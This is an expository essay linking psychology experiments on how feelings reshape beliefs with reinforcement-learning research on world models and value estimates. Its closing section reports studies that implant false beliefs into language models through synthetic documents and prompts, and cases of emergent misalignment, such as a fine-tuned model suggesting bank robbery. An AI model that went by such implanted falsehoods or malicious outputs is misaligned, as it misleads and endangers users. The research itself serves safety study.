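The hypnotised people changed their beliefs to suit their new feelings. They came to see the policy as promoting or blocking different values than before, and they rated the values connected with it as more important. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times for the topics that mattered to people and less than once in 5,000 for the others. Their beliefs about topics Rosenberg had not mentioned stayed the same. They kept arguing for their new views while awake, until he lifted the amnesia two weeks later. The control group received the same instruction while awake and reported the new feelings, but didn't change their beliefs.

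In terms of the expected utility formula, people's feeling about a policy is the output, and the inputs are what they think the policy will do and how much they care about those effects. Rosenberg changed the feeling, and this changed both inputs.

Rosenberg hypnotised only eleven people, all unusually hypnotisable, and they may just have been trying to please him. Anavi (1963), in *The influence of hypnosis on the recall of cognitively dissonant material*, cites experiments in which people who resist hypnosis produced most of its effects when they had a reason to. Someone pretending to favour a policy would naturally think of arguments for it. The control group is partial evidence against this explanation, because they also had a reason to please Rosenberg but did not change their beliefs. However, they remembered why they had reported a new feeling, while the hypnotised people had a strong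 feeling and no memory of its cause. The hypnotised people may therefore have concluded that they must have had good reasons for it.

Reasons can also change feelings. Buechele describes a 1965 experiment in which 40 students heard an 11-minute talk against racial prejudice. On one of two scales, those who heard it under hypnosis became more favourable to Black people than those who heard it awake, and the difference lasted more than two weeks.

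### A network of facts and feelings

Mid-century psychologists had several theories of how people make their attitudes consistent, but Simon and Holyoak (2002), in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*, report that none became a general account of how people form attitudes and make decisions. The idea later returned as constraint satisfaction, in which the elements of a network adjust until they fit together as well as they can. Holyoak and Simon (1999) trace these models to a 1981 model of how people recognise letters and words.

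Each fact, feeling or conclusion is a node in the network. Its activation is a number, here between −1 and 1, for how strongly the person accepts or rejects it. Positive links connect nodes that go together and negative links connect nodes that conflict. Every link works in both directions. At each step, node i receives the activation a of its neighbours, multiplied by the weights w of the links:

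n_i = Σ w_ij × a_j

In a common version of the update rule, the node's new activation is:

a_i + n_i × (1 − a_i) if n_i is positive

a_i + n_i × (1 + a_i) if n_i is negative

The factors in brackets keep the activation between −1 and 1. Most models also make activations fade a little at each step, but the following example leaves this out. The updates repeat until the activations stop changing.

Suppose a university accuses a student of copying from her notes in an exam. She sat crouched over her desk, perhaps to hide the notes, though she blames an old back injury. The network has one node for sympathy with her, one for the conclusion that she is innocent, and one for the claim that she was hiding notes. A link of 0.4 joins sympathy to innocence, and a link of −0.4 joins innocence to hiding notes. There is no direct link between sympathy and hiding notes.

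| Step | Sympathy | She is innocent | She was hiding notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.10 |

In the first step, innocence receives 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12. In the second, its input to the claim about hiding notes is −0.4 × 0.12 = −0.048, and that claim falls from 0.20 to 0.14. By the fourth step, someone who was inclined to think she was hiding notes is now inclined to deny it, without having learned anything new about why she crouched.

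If we swap the starting values of sympathy and hiding notes, the result reverses. Innocence falls to −0.48 after four steps, hiding notes rises to 0.63, and sympathy falls to −0.10. The same links can therefore change beliefs about the facts to match a feeling, or change the feeling to match those beliefs.

The network has no node for a wish to find her innocent, though we could add one to represent Kunda's directional goals. Sympathy strengthens the belief that she is innocent, which strengthens the sympathy, which strengthens the belief again. The network therefore counts the same starting feeling repeatedly, a mistake that a Bayesian would avoid.

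In the halo effect, a general impression of a person similarly shapes judgements of their particular traits. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students a teacher with a foreign accent who behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent more appealing. Those who saw the cold version tended to think that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made those traits less appealing.

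### Legal cases with nothing at stake

If people make facts and conclusions fit even when they don't want a particular conclusion, they should do it when they have no stake in the outcome and no decision to make. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, tested this on university students with an invented libel case. A software company called Quest sues an investor, Jack Smith, who posted a gloomy message about Quest online shortly before the company collapsed. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether Smith acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which can't.

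The students first judged similar points in unrelated settings. In one experiment, 125 students then read the case, believing they only had to memorise the arguments. The researchers asked them to act as the judge only after they had rated the arguments. In another, with 166 students, some expected to decide the case, some to hear more about it later, and some to explain it to another student.

The table gives the average gap, on a scale from −5 to 5, between students who eventually sided with Quest and those who sided with Smith. It also gives Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when people's answers to different questions are unrelated and near 1 when they are highly consistent.

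| | Before reading the case | After reading it | After giving a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising: gap | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Memorising: alpha | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Three different tasks: gap | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |
| Three different tasks: alpha | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Most of the change came before anyone gave a verdict, and students who expected to decide the case changed no more than the others. When 25 students answered the questions twice without reading the case, their answers showed no change, so answering twice did not cause the change in those who read it.

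The gap alone proves little, since anyone who finds Quest's arguments better should side with Quest. The rise in alpha is stronger evidence, because it shows that students who accepted one of Quest's points tended to accept the rest, even though thinking that Smith acted out of spite is no reason to think that the internet resembles a newspaper. An earlier experiment by Holyoak and Simon supports this interpretation. When they made one of 12 arguments more favourable to one side, people's judgments of the other arguments shifted towards that side too, including some that were unrelated to the change. The students may still have privately picked a side while memorising, though nobody had given them a reason to want that side to win.

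In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read found the same pattern in a legal case with many pieces of evidence. Varying the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof changed how many people chose each verdict, but people's views of the evidence still shifted in the same way towards the verdict they chose. When people changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed to match.

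### Measuring and changing emotions

These experiments measured judgments of fact but not feelings. Simon, Stenstrom and Read, in *The Coherence Effect* (2015), measured both in four online studies.

In the first study, 178 people read about a couple, Jenny and Mark, and judged how committed Jenny was. Those who thought she wasn't committed interpreted her ambiguous behaviour less charitably. They also liked her less, felt angrier with her and more sympathetic to Mark, and were more in favour of the couple breaking up. They were no angrier with Mark, which suggests that they weren't simply in a worse mood.

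The second study changed a fact: how certain an eyewitness was. In the scenario, Jason Wells stands trial for killing a security guard during a theft. The eyewitness identifies him, but a colleague saw him across town about 40 minutes after the crime, and the drive usually takes 45. Among 538 participants, 61% found him guilty if the eyewitness was "absolutely certain" and 35% if the eyewitness was "not certain at all". With the certain eyewitness, people also felt angrier with Wells and less sympathetic, wanted more strongly to see him convicted, and were less impressed by evidence in his favour, such as the alibi.

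Simon and colleagues attribute this last effect to the network because they treat the alibi and the identification as independent. But part of it could be sound reasoning. If a good witness makes it more likely that Wells is guilty, it is also more likely that he somehow made the drive in 40 minutes. Counting the weakened alibi as further evidence of guilt, however, would be a mistake.

The third study changed an emotion instead. Its 394 participants read a longer version of the story about the crouching student and judged whether the student, named Debbie Miller, had cheated in an exam. Half of them also read that a suspected drunk driver had killed her younger brother a few months earlier.

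| | Brother not mentioned | Brother killed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided that she cheated | 48% | 30% |
| Average estimate of the chance that she cheated | 51% | 38% |
| Agreement with innocent readings of the evidence (−5 to 5) | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Sympathy with her (7-point scale) | 4.11 | 4.46 |
| Anger with her (7-point scale) | 2.51 | 2.07 |

The death is no evidence about why she crouched or whether the exam supervisor was too eager to catch someone. But these figures leave out 47 people who read about the death, 43 of whom said that a tragedy makes a student more likely to cheat. They felt more sympathy than the others, at 5.04, yet 62% of them decided that she had cheated. Including them raises the share who thought she cheated to about 36%, so the effect is smaller but still there. Their answers also suggest that how sympathy affects a verdict depends on what people believe about grief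 and cheating, which is part of their world model.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came through sympathy. The story of the brother explained about 4% of the variation in people's estimates of her guilt, but only 1% of the variation in their sympathy and 2% in their anger. Perhaps the questions about emotion were too crude, or the story affected the verdict in some other way, such as by making punishment seem cruel.

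The fourth study tried to change which side people wanted to win. Some of its 423 participants read that cheats had been prospering at the university at the expense of honest students, and 59% of them decided that Debbie had cheated, compared with 43% of those who read mixed information. Among those who read that the university had been too zealous, the figure was only slightly lower, at 39%, and they didn't want her to win any more than the mixed-information group did. The background information has some bearing on the case, although Simon and colleagues consider it irrelevant. If many students cheat and get away with it, any particular suspect is somewhat more likely to be guilty.

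Simon and colleagues also built networks like the one above for the two studies of Debbie, using more nodes and weights of 0.1 and −0.18. The effects of the experimental conditions on the activations correlated with their effects on people's answers, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.86, so such a process could produce roughly the observed pattern. But the researchers chose which nodes to connect, and they acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain where the connections come from. For example, people who thought Wells did it might have liked him more if he had killed a terrorist who was about to destroy a city.

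An earlier study of Debbie's case, *Hot Cognitions in Coherence-Based Reasoning and Decision-Making* (Read, Simon and Stenstrom, 2010), assigned 296 people to investigate for Debbie, for both sides or for the university. The groups put the chance that she cheated at 33%, 43% and 53% respectively, and their liking for her and reading of the evidence followed the same order. All three groups rated their own objectivity at about 8 out of 11, so they didn't notice the bias. Because the roles gave people a side to favour, this is partly a study of motivated reasoning. The data fitted two explanations equally well. Either the role changed people's view of the facts and so their view of her guilt, or it changed their view of her guilt and so their view of the facts. Read and colleagues take this as a sign of influence in both directions, although a one-way process could give the same result if people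 answered all the questions at about the same time.

### Belief overkill

The political scientist Robert Jervis noticed in the 1970s that supporters of a ban on nuclear tests believed that testing was a serious medical danger, did little to improve weapons, and increased international tension. Opponents tended to deny all three, even though the danger of fallout has no bearing on whether tests improve weapons. Jervis called this pattern "belief overkill".

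Baron looked for belief overkill in an experiment shortly after the 2004 US election (*Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, 2009). Each of 171 people compared 36 pairs of imaginary candidates. In each pair, one candidate took the conservative side on a moral issue, such as abortion, and the liberal side on another issue, such as taxes, while the other did the reverse. Participants said which candidate they preferred and which candidate each issue favoured.

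Suppose someone opposes abortion and usually prefers low taxes. If they like a candidate for opposing abortion, belief overkill would lead them to count even that candidate's tax increases in the candidate's favour. Baron tested this by using people's answers about one issue, taken from other pairs, to predict how they would judge the issue paired with it. Taking the answers from other pairs ruled out the possibility that people were just giving the same answer twice in a row.

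The effect was real but small. For each extra point on a five-point scale by which someone favoured one side of the moral issue, their judgment of the other issue moved about 0.09 points in the same direction. The effect of the other issue on the moral one was about 0.01, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 6% of judgments reversed, so that a position counted for a candidate when it usually counted against. But when people strongly favoured a candidate, 83% of the reversals helped that candidate.

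Many people accepted that their preferred candidate was wrong about something. On average, participants said that the two issues favoured different candidates in a third of the pairs. A quarter said this for at most 7% of pairs, and another quarter for at least 56%. People who reported less conflict showed more belief overkill, though this was clear only after Baron accounted for how quickly they answered. Some who reported no conflict may have been conservative on moral issues and liberal on the rest, or the reverse, so each pair offered them a candidate they agreed with completely.

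Baron thinks people deceive themselves because they want to avoid inconsistency, but that desire doesn't favour either candidate. The experiment also concerned only people's evaluations of policies, so it doesn't show whether they changed their beliefs about what a tax would do.

In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto studied how people deal with acts that seem wrong in themselves but may have good results, such as killing one person to save several. The more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less they expected it to do any good and the more harm they expected from it. People showed the same pattern on real issues, and it was stronger among those with firmer moral convictions and those who thought they knew more about the topic.

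Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment, because people could have formed their moral views from their beliefs about consequences. They gave people essays arguing that the death penalty is inherently right or inherently wrong, without mentioning its effects. The essays changed what people believed about the death penalty's benefits and drawbacks. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, evidence about deterrence changed beliefs about deterrence but hardly changed support for the death penalty among liberals. Settled moral views may therefore affect beliefs more easily than beliefs affect them, whereas feelings about a stranger such as Jason Wells change readily with the facts. Comparing the two experiments is only suggestive, because they used different materials and measures.

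### Two consistent sets of facts and values

The network of beliefs and feelings about the crouching student can settle into a state in which she had a bad back, is innocent and deserves sympathy, or one in which she hid her notes, is guilty and deserves none. Neither state contains any sign that it is wrong. If a mind consists of fragments that each settle in this way, a person could hold two incompatible world models, each with a different set of values to match.

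The experiments support only part of this idea. They show that different people can read the same ambiguous case and reach opposing views of the facts, with feelings to match, and that someone who changes their verdict also changes their view of the facts. No participant kept both versions and switched between them depending on the situation. Most participants also judged strangers in a single session, and even Rosenberg's hypnotised subjects had only one set of beliefs and feelings at a time. The claim that a lasting fragment would come with its own values is an inference from how the process seems to work.

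Many of the values that changed in these studies were also instrumental. People who wanted Jason Wells convicted and people who wanted him cleared presumably agreed that murderers should go to prison and innocent men should not. If a recording proved he was elsewhere, most of the anger should disappear along with the belief in his guilt. Combining the two groups' beliefs would therefore bring their feelings closer together too.

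Other values would be harder to reconcile. Rosenberg's subjects changed how important they considered the values themselves, and Liu and Ditto's essays were about whether an act is wrong regardless of its results. Suppose two people agree about the effects of the death penalty but disagree about whether the state may kill. As long as they share their beliefs, a merged agent can give weight to both people under Harsanyi's theorem. If each then adopts beliefs about deterrence that suit their moral view, they differ in both beliefs and values, and under Mongin's theorem the merged agent must usually ignore one of them. An outsider who met them at this point could not easily tell that the disagreement had started with values. This would be easier to discover if people could support a policy while admitting its drawbacks, as some of Baron's participants could support a candidate they partly disagreed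 with.

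## World models and value estimates in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning programs, unlike language models, store their world model and their values as separate sets of numbers, so researchers can change one and measure the effect on the other. Psychologists, by contrast, have to infer people's beliefs and feelings from their answers.

### The Bellman equation

A reinforcement learning agent moves through states, such as positions on a board or water levels in a reservoir. At each step it takes an action, receives a number called a reward and enters a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may come next:

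V(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s) × V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, r(s) is the expected reward in s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Although V appears on both sides, the agent can solve the equation by starting with any values for V, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the results as the new values.

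The reward function r corresponds to terminal value. The value function V corresponds to instrumental value because it measures the reward expected to follow from a state, so it changes whenever P changes. The parallel is imperfect because designers choose the reward, and a trained agent may pursue something else.

Suppose a full reservoir earns 1 unit a week from electricity. Each week there is a small probability p of a flood, which costs 100 and ends the process. With γ = 0.9, the value of a full reservoir is:

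V = 1 + 0.9 × ((1 − p) × V − 100p)

V is −6.8 if the probability is 0.02, its true value, and 0.9 if the model mistakenly puts it at 0.01. If draining the reservoir is worth 0, an agent with the correct model drains it and an agent with the mistaken model keeps it full, though both have the same reward function. Starting from V = 0, one pass through the formula gives −0.8 and 0.1, a difference of 0.9. The difference grows to 7.7 with repeated passes because the same error applies to every week.

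Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, point out that accurate models are harder to learn in more complex environments. Designers therefore have to decide which errors to tolerate.

### Value equivalence

One answer is to tolerate any model error that leaves the values right. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if both give the same Bellman update for every policy and value function in a chosen set. An agent that plans only with those policies and value functions can use either model.

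For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A is worth 0, B is worth 10, and a third state, C, is worth 5. The even-chance model describes this correctly. The certain model predicts C every time. Leaving out rewards and discounting, they give the action these values:

| | Even-chance model | Certain model |
|---|---|---|
| C is worth 5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 5 |
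| C is worth 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0 |

As long as C is worth 5, comparing values alone cannot show that the certain model is false. If C loses its value, the two models give different value estimates, even though nobody has learned anything new about where the action leads. A model learned under one set of values can therefore give wrong estimates under another.

Some changes of values, such as doubling all three or adding 3 to each, would leave the two models in agreement and so would not expose the error. Grimm and colleagues proved that a model which is right for some value functions is also right for any weighted sum of them, so only a value function that is not such a sum can rule out more models. In the example, every model that gives A and B the same probability and gives C the rest has an expected value of 5, so many wrong models are acceptable. Adding the values 0, 10 and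 0 to the training leaves only the true model. In general, as designers add policies and value functions, the set of acceptable models shrinks until it contains only the true model, or no model at all if the true one is too complicated for the agent to represent.

Grimm and colleagues also count the reward function as part of the model, which creates another ambiguity. A model that predicts a reward of 5 followed by state A also gives the action a value of 5. The false reward offsets the false belief about the next state, much as a change in utilities can offset a change in credences under Savage's method. Grimm and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their experiments by training the model to predict rewards separately.

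The value equivalence principle is most useful when a model is too small to represent everything. Researchers usually train a model to make the observed transitions as probable as possible, which spreads its capacity over details that may not matter. Grimm and colleagues compared this method with value-equivalent training on small navigation, catching and balancing tasks. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when their capacity was most restricted.

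### Tests of MuZero

The best-known program of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its designers trained the model to predict rewards, values and the program's choice of moves, but not what the board or screen would look like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as deliberately misspecified, meaning that designers keep it correct about values even where it is wrong about observations.

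*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model predicts values accurately. The researchers trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The errors were close to zero one or two steps ahead, but they grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

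MuZero normally plans by using its learned model to search over sequences of actions, guided by a learned policy that favors promising actions. When He et al. removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much less well than planning with a perfect model. Besides saving time, the guidance therefore seems to keep the search among actions where the model is accurate.

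These experiments changed the agents' policies but not their rewards, so they don't directly test what happens when values change. But an agent with new values usually needs to act differently, and the model was least accurate for unfamiliar actions. A MuZero agent that suddenly acquired another agent's goals would probably have a poor model for pursuing them.

Voelcker and colleagues found a different problem, which arises when such a model can make random predictions. MuZero's training penalises the squared difference between the value of a predicted state and the value of what actually followed. In the example with C worth 5, a sample from the even-chance model is wrong by 10 half the time, so its average penalty is 50. The certain model is always wrong by 5, so its penalty is 25. Training therefore favours the certain model, even though it is false.

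That does no harm while C is worth exactly 5. If C is worth 4, the certain model's penalty is (16 + 36) / 2 = 26, still well below the true model's 50. Training then selects the certain model, which gives the action a value of 4 when its true value is 5. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions from the penalty. This reduces the true model's penalty from 50 to 25 and leaves the certain model's at 26, so training selects the true model.

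A perfect model does not guarantee correct values either. If the same training also adjusts the value function, it compares each predicted state, whether A or B, with a real A half the time and a real B the other half, which pulls the values of both states towards 5. The agent would still value the action correctly but would no longer value B above A. To avoid this, Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values of states directly from experience. Correcting the penalty clearly improved performance in simulations of a humanoid body when the same loss trained both the model and the values. It made less difference in simulations of a dog.

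MuZero's original model avoids these problems because it is deterministic, predicting a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, some deterministic model gives the correct expected value one step ahead even when the environment is stochastic.

### Changing the rewards

Some designers prepare agents for new rewards from the start. They choose a list of features that might matter, such as electricity, floods and spawning fish. For each state s and action a, the agent learns ψ_i(s, a), the discounted amount of feature i that it can expect if it takes the action and then follows its policy. These quantities are called successor features. Given a weight w_i for how much each feature matters, the value of the action is:

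Q(s, a) = Σ w_i × ψ_i(s, a)

In a successor-feature agent, the weights represent terminal values, and the successor features represent how much of each feature the agent expects to encounter. If a feature such as fish becomes more important, the agent can change that feature's weight and recompute its value estimates. However, the successor features depend on the policy, and the agent can't adopt a value that its designers left out of the feature set. This second limitation is a small version of the problem of translating values between ontologies.

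*Robust Successor Features* (2026) tests whether agents can handle changes in both the rewards and the workings of the environment. At test time, the researchers gave each agent the true reward weights and the true probabilities, so the agents only had to work out the consequences.

| What varied in training | Average error in values |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | 0.063 |
| Rewards only | 0.186 |
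| Transition probabilities only | 0.263 |

The agent trained with only one reward estimated values accurately near that reward, no matter how the probabilities changed, but became much less accurate as the reward moved away from it. It still chose better actions than the agent trained with many rewards but only one set of probabilities. Large errors in value don't always lead to bad decisions, because an agent can misjudge how good every action is and still rank the best one first. Similarly, large disagreements about a flood don't always change what a dam operator does.

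An agent that can already pursue many goals is in a better position. Richens and colleagues' proof that competent agents contain world models also limits how wrong those models can be. If an agent can pursue goals with up to n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in each transition probability P is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

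For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a transition probability of 0.5 is off by at most about 0.07. For rare events, the maximum error is larger relative to the probability. If the true probability of a flood is 0.02, the maximum error is 0.021, so the agent could estimate it at 0.01, the mistake that made the reservoir look worth keeping full. Richens and colleagues also proved that someone who knows only how an agent pursues immediate goals can't derive any useful bounds on its world model, even if the agent always chooses perfectly.

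*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough, and that the result still holds when agents randomize their choices. Like value equivalence, these theorems imply that variety in an agent's goals constrains its beliefs. Two agents with one narrow goal each could both succeed with incompatible world models. If both could achieve a wide range of long-term goals in the same environment, their models would have to be nearly the same, though they might still use them for opposite purposes.

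### Agreement without accuracy

Designers often train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same experience but start with different random parameters. If the models disagree about what an action will do, the agent can avoid the action or try it to find out. Averaging the models' predictions treats them as a Bayesian mixture with equal weights, unless the designers give more accurate models more weight.

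Whether an agent detects disagreement in an ensemble depends on which outputs it compares. If one member has learned the even-chance model and another the certain model, both estimate that the action is worth 5, though they predict entirely different next states. An agent that compares only their values will get no signal to be cautious. If C then becomes worth 0, their estimates will be 5 and 0, and the average of 2.5 will also be wrong. Comparing predicted states would expose the disagreement earlier, but no comparison would help if every member had learned the certain model.

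Designers can also train a model and a value function to agree with each other. Older methods such as Dyna use the model to generate imaginary experience and adjust only the values to fit it. In self-consistency training, the agent adjusts both the model and the values until the two sides of the Bellman equation match. Some versions of this method, when added to ordinary training on real experience, improve the agent's value estimates and its choice of actions.

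But a world model and a value function can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the reservoir example, a flood probability of 0.01 and a value of 0.9 satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, and so do a probability of 0.02 and a value of −6.8. Only experience of the river can show which pair is right. Even a model in which nothing ever happens and no state earns any reward agrees with a value function that is 0 everywhere.

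Adjusting both sides also allows values to change beliefs. Suppose the agent has the correct flood probability of 0.02 but still values a full reservoir at 0.9. The right-hand side of the equation comes to about 0, which doesn't match that value. The agent could remove the mismatch by lowering the value, which would be correct, or by lowering the probability of a flood to 0.01. The second adjustment is similar to how Rosenberg's hypnotised subjects changed their beliefs to fit a new feeling. Real data should limit this, but floods are rare, so the agent may have little data on them.

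### Delusional bias

Value estimates can also conflict because they assume different things about what the agent itself will do. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, identified this problem in Q-learning, a widely used method that needs no world model. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step it moves its estimate towards

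r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The formula assumes that the agent will be able to take the best action there. In large problems, however, the agent calculates all its estimates from a limited set of adjustable numbers. Some combinations of choices may then be impossible, because no setting of those numbers would make the agent prefer all of them.

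Lu and colleagues' example amounts to a row of four rooms. The agent starts in room 1 and in each room can stop or go on, with no discounting. Going on leads to the next room, except in room 4, where it earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping in room 1 earns 0.3, then has a 10% chance of moving the agent to room 4 and otherwise ends the episode. Stopping in any other room ends the episode with no reward. The agent estimates the value of each action using only two adjustable numbers, x and y, and takes the action with the higher estimate.

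| Room | Estimate for stopping | Estimate for going on | Choice if x = −2, y = 0.5 | Choice after Q-learning (x ≈ −0.235, y ≈ 0.279) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0.8x | Stop | Stop |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8x | Stop | Stop |
| 3 | 0 | −x | Go on | Go on |
| 4 | y | −x | Go on | Stop |

Going on in every room would earn 2, but the agent can't do that because it goes on from room 2 only if x is positive and from room 3 only if x is negative. Its best policy is to stop in room 1 and go on if it reaches room 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. The settings x = −2 and y = 0.5 produce this policy.

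Q-learning doesn't keep those settings. With x = −2, the agent correctly estimates that going on from room 3 is worth 2. The update therefore pushes the estimate for going on from room 2 toward the same value, which would require x = 2.5. But a positive x would make the agent stop in room 3, so the reward of 2 would no longer be available. The updates pull x in opposite directions until it settles at about −0.235. The agent then stops in room 4 and gets only 0.3 instead of 2.

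Each update in this example is reasonable on its own assumption about what the agent will do next, but the updates combine values whose assumptions can't all hold. Lu and colleagues call the resulting error delusional bias. They argue that more data or computing power won't remove it, and that a larger network won't either, since any network of fixed size makes some combinations of choices impossible. In another of their examples, the bias leads an agent trained to maximise long-run reward to earn less of it than an agent trained to care only about immediate reward.

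Their remedy is to keep a separate value for each consistent set of assumptions. For room 3, the agent records that going on is worth 2 if x is negative. It passes both the value and the condition back to room 2. Going on from room 2 requires a positive x, so the agent rules out going on in both rooms. It then picks the consistent set that gives the starting state the highest value. In the example, it keeps eight sets and finds the policy worth 0.5.

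Lu and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy the agent can represent. They tested it on small grids with randomly chosen features. Ordinary methods produced policies that earned no reward in 9 of 10 trials on one grid and in all 10 on a larger one. The new method came close to the best possible reward.

This remedy resembles a Bayesian mixture, but an agent with a mixture can't choose which of its world models is true, so it must weight them by evidence. In the four rooms, the assumptions are about the agent's own future choices, so it can choose the set of assumptions it values most. Choosing beliefs about the river this way would be wishful thinking.

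Keeping every consistent set is impractical in large problems. In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) keep a limited number and add a penalty when the agent's preferred actions differ from those its earlier updates assumed. They started with networks that had already learned to play 59 Atari games and retrained only the last layer of each. Scores rose by 189% on average, but a few games account for much of the gain, including one whose score rose 35-fold.

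A fairer comparison is between ConQUR and the best of 16 copies of each network that the researchers retrained independently without the penalty. ConQUR scored at least 10% higher in 16 games, 1% to 10% higher in 19, about the same in 16 and lower in 8. Both methods had several candidates to choose from, so that alone doesn't explain the gain. Consistency probably contributed, though ConQUR also deliberately explored more varied choices. In some games a stronger penalty made the agent worse, perhaps because it held the agent to assumptions from early in training, when its value estimates were still poor.

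## What happens to a language model's values when its beliefs are changed

In a language model, beliefs and values depend on the same weights, so training that changes one may also change the other. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers taught models bad arithmetic, false news or one side of an economic debate. They then asked about unrelated matters, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Many of the models answered differently from before, some maliciously. To interpret these results, we first need to know whether the training changed what a model believes or only what it says.

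### How deeply models hold implanted beliefs

Slocum and colleagues found that models usually keep beliefs implanted through synthetic documents when challenged, but often lose beliefs that come only from a prompt. Mechanistic editing, which overwrites the part of a network that links a subject to a fact, did worst. Edited models often learned one consequence of the new fact and missed the rest.

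Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken beliefs implanted in a model through documents. While reasoning, one model brought up the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, compared it with the implanted figure of 450°F, and chose 450°F.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. Standard probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from documents or from a prompt. But the model abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged, so a probe's classification alone is weak evidence that a belief is firm.

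Slocum and colleagues then trained probes to find internal differences between implanted falsehoods and truths. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the falsehood. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected that instead.

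Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each fact in the tag before its document, then tested it on new facts. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

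These beliefs were weaker than those of models trained on documents about one particular fact, and the model gave them up more often when a user objected twice. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely in the trained model. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised the belief rate, but it may only have taught the model not to reveal its source. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

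### Emergent misalignment from harmless errors

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and science. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

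Much of that advice could hurt someone who followed it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, asked whether harmless falsehoods would have the same effect if the model disbelieved them. They chose school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers to questions in each subject, then rewrote them three times to make them worse. Another model rated every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. The table shows examples from a smaller model.

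| Level | A maths problem whose answer is 108 | Where to see the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
| 5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The ratings covered the reasoning as well as the final answer, which is why 240 can count as more wrong than 324.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and compared these with copies trained on correct answers. They measured belief with a multiple-choice test and a truth probe, both on questions left out of the training. The multiple-choice test offered the true answer alongside a wrong answer from each level, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each. To measure misalignment, they used Betley's open-ended questions and a second set from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

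The less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Scores on a general knowledge test barely fell, except for a modest drop in some of the trivia models, so damage to the model's abilities doesn't explain the trend.

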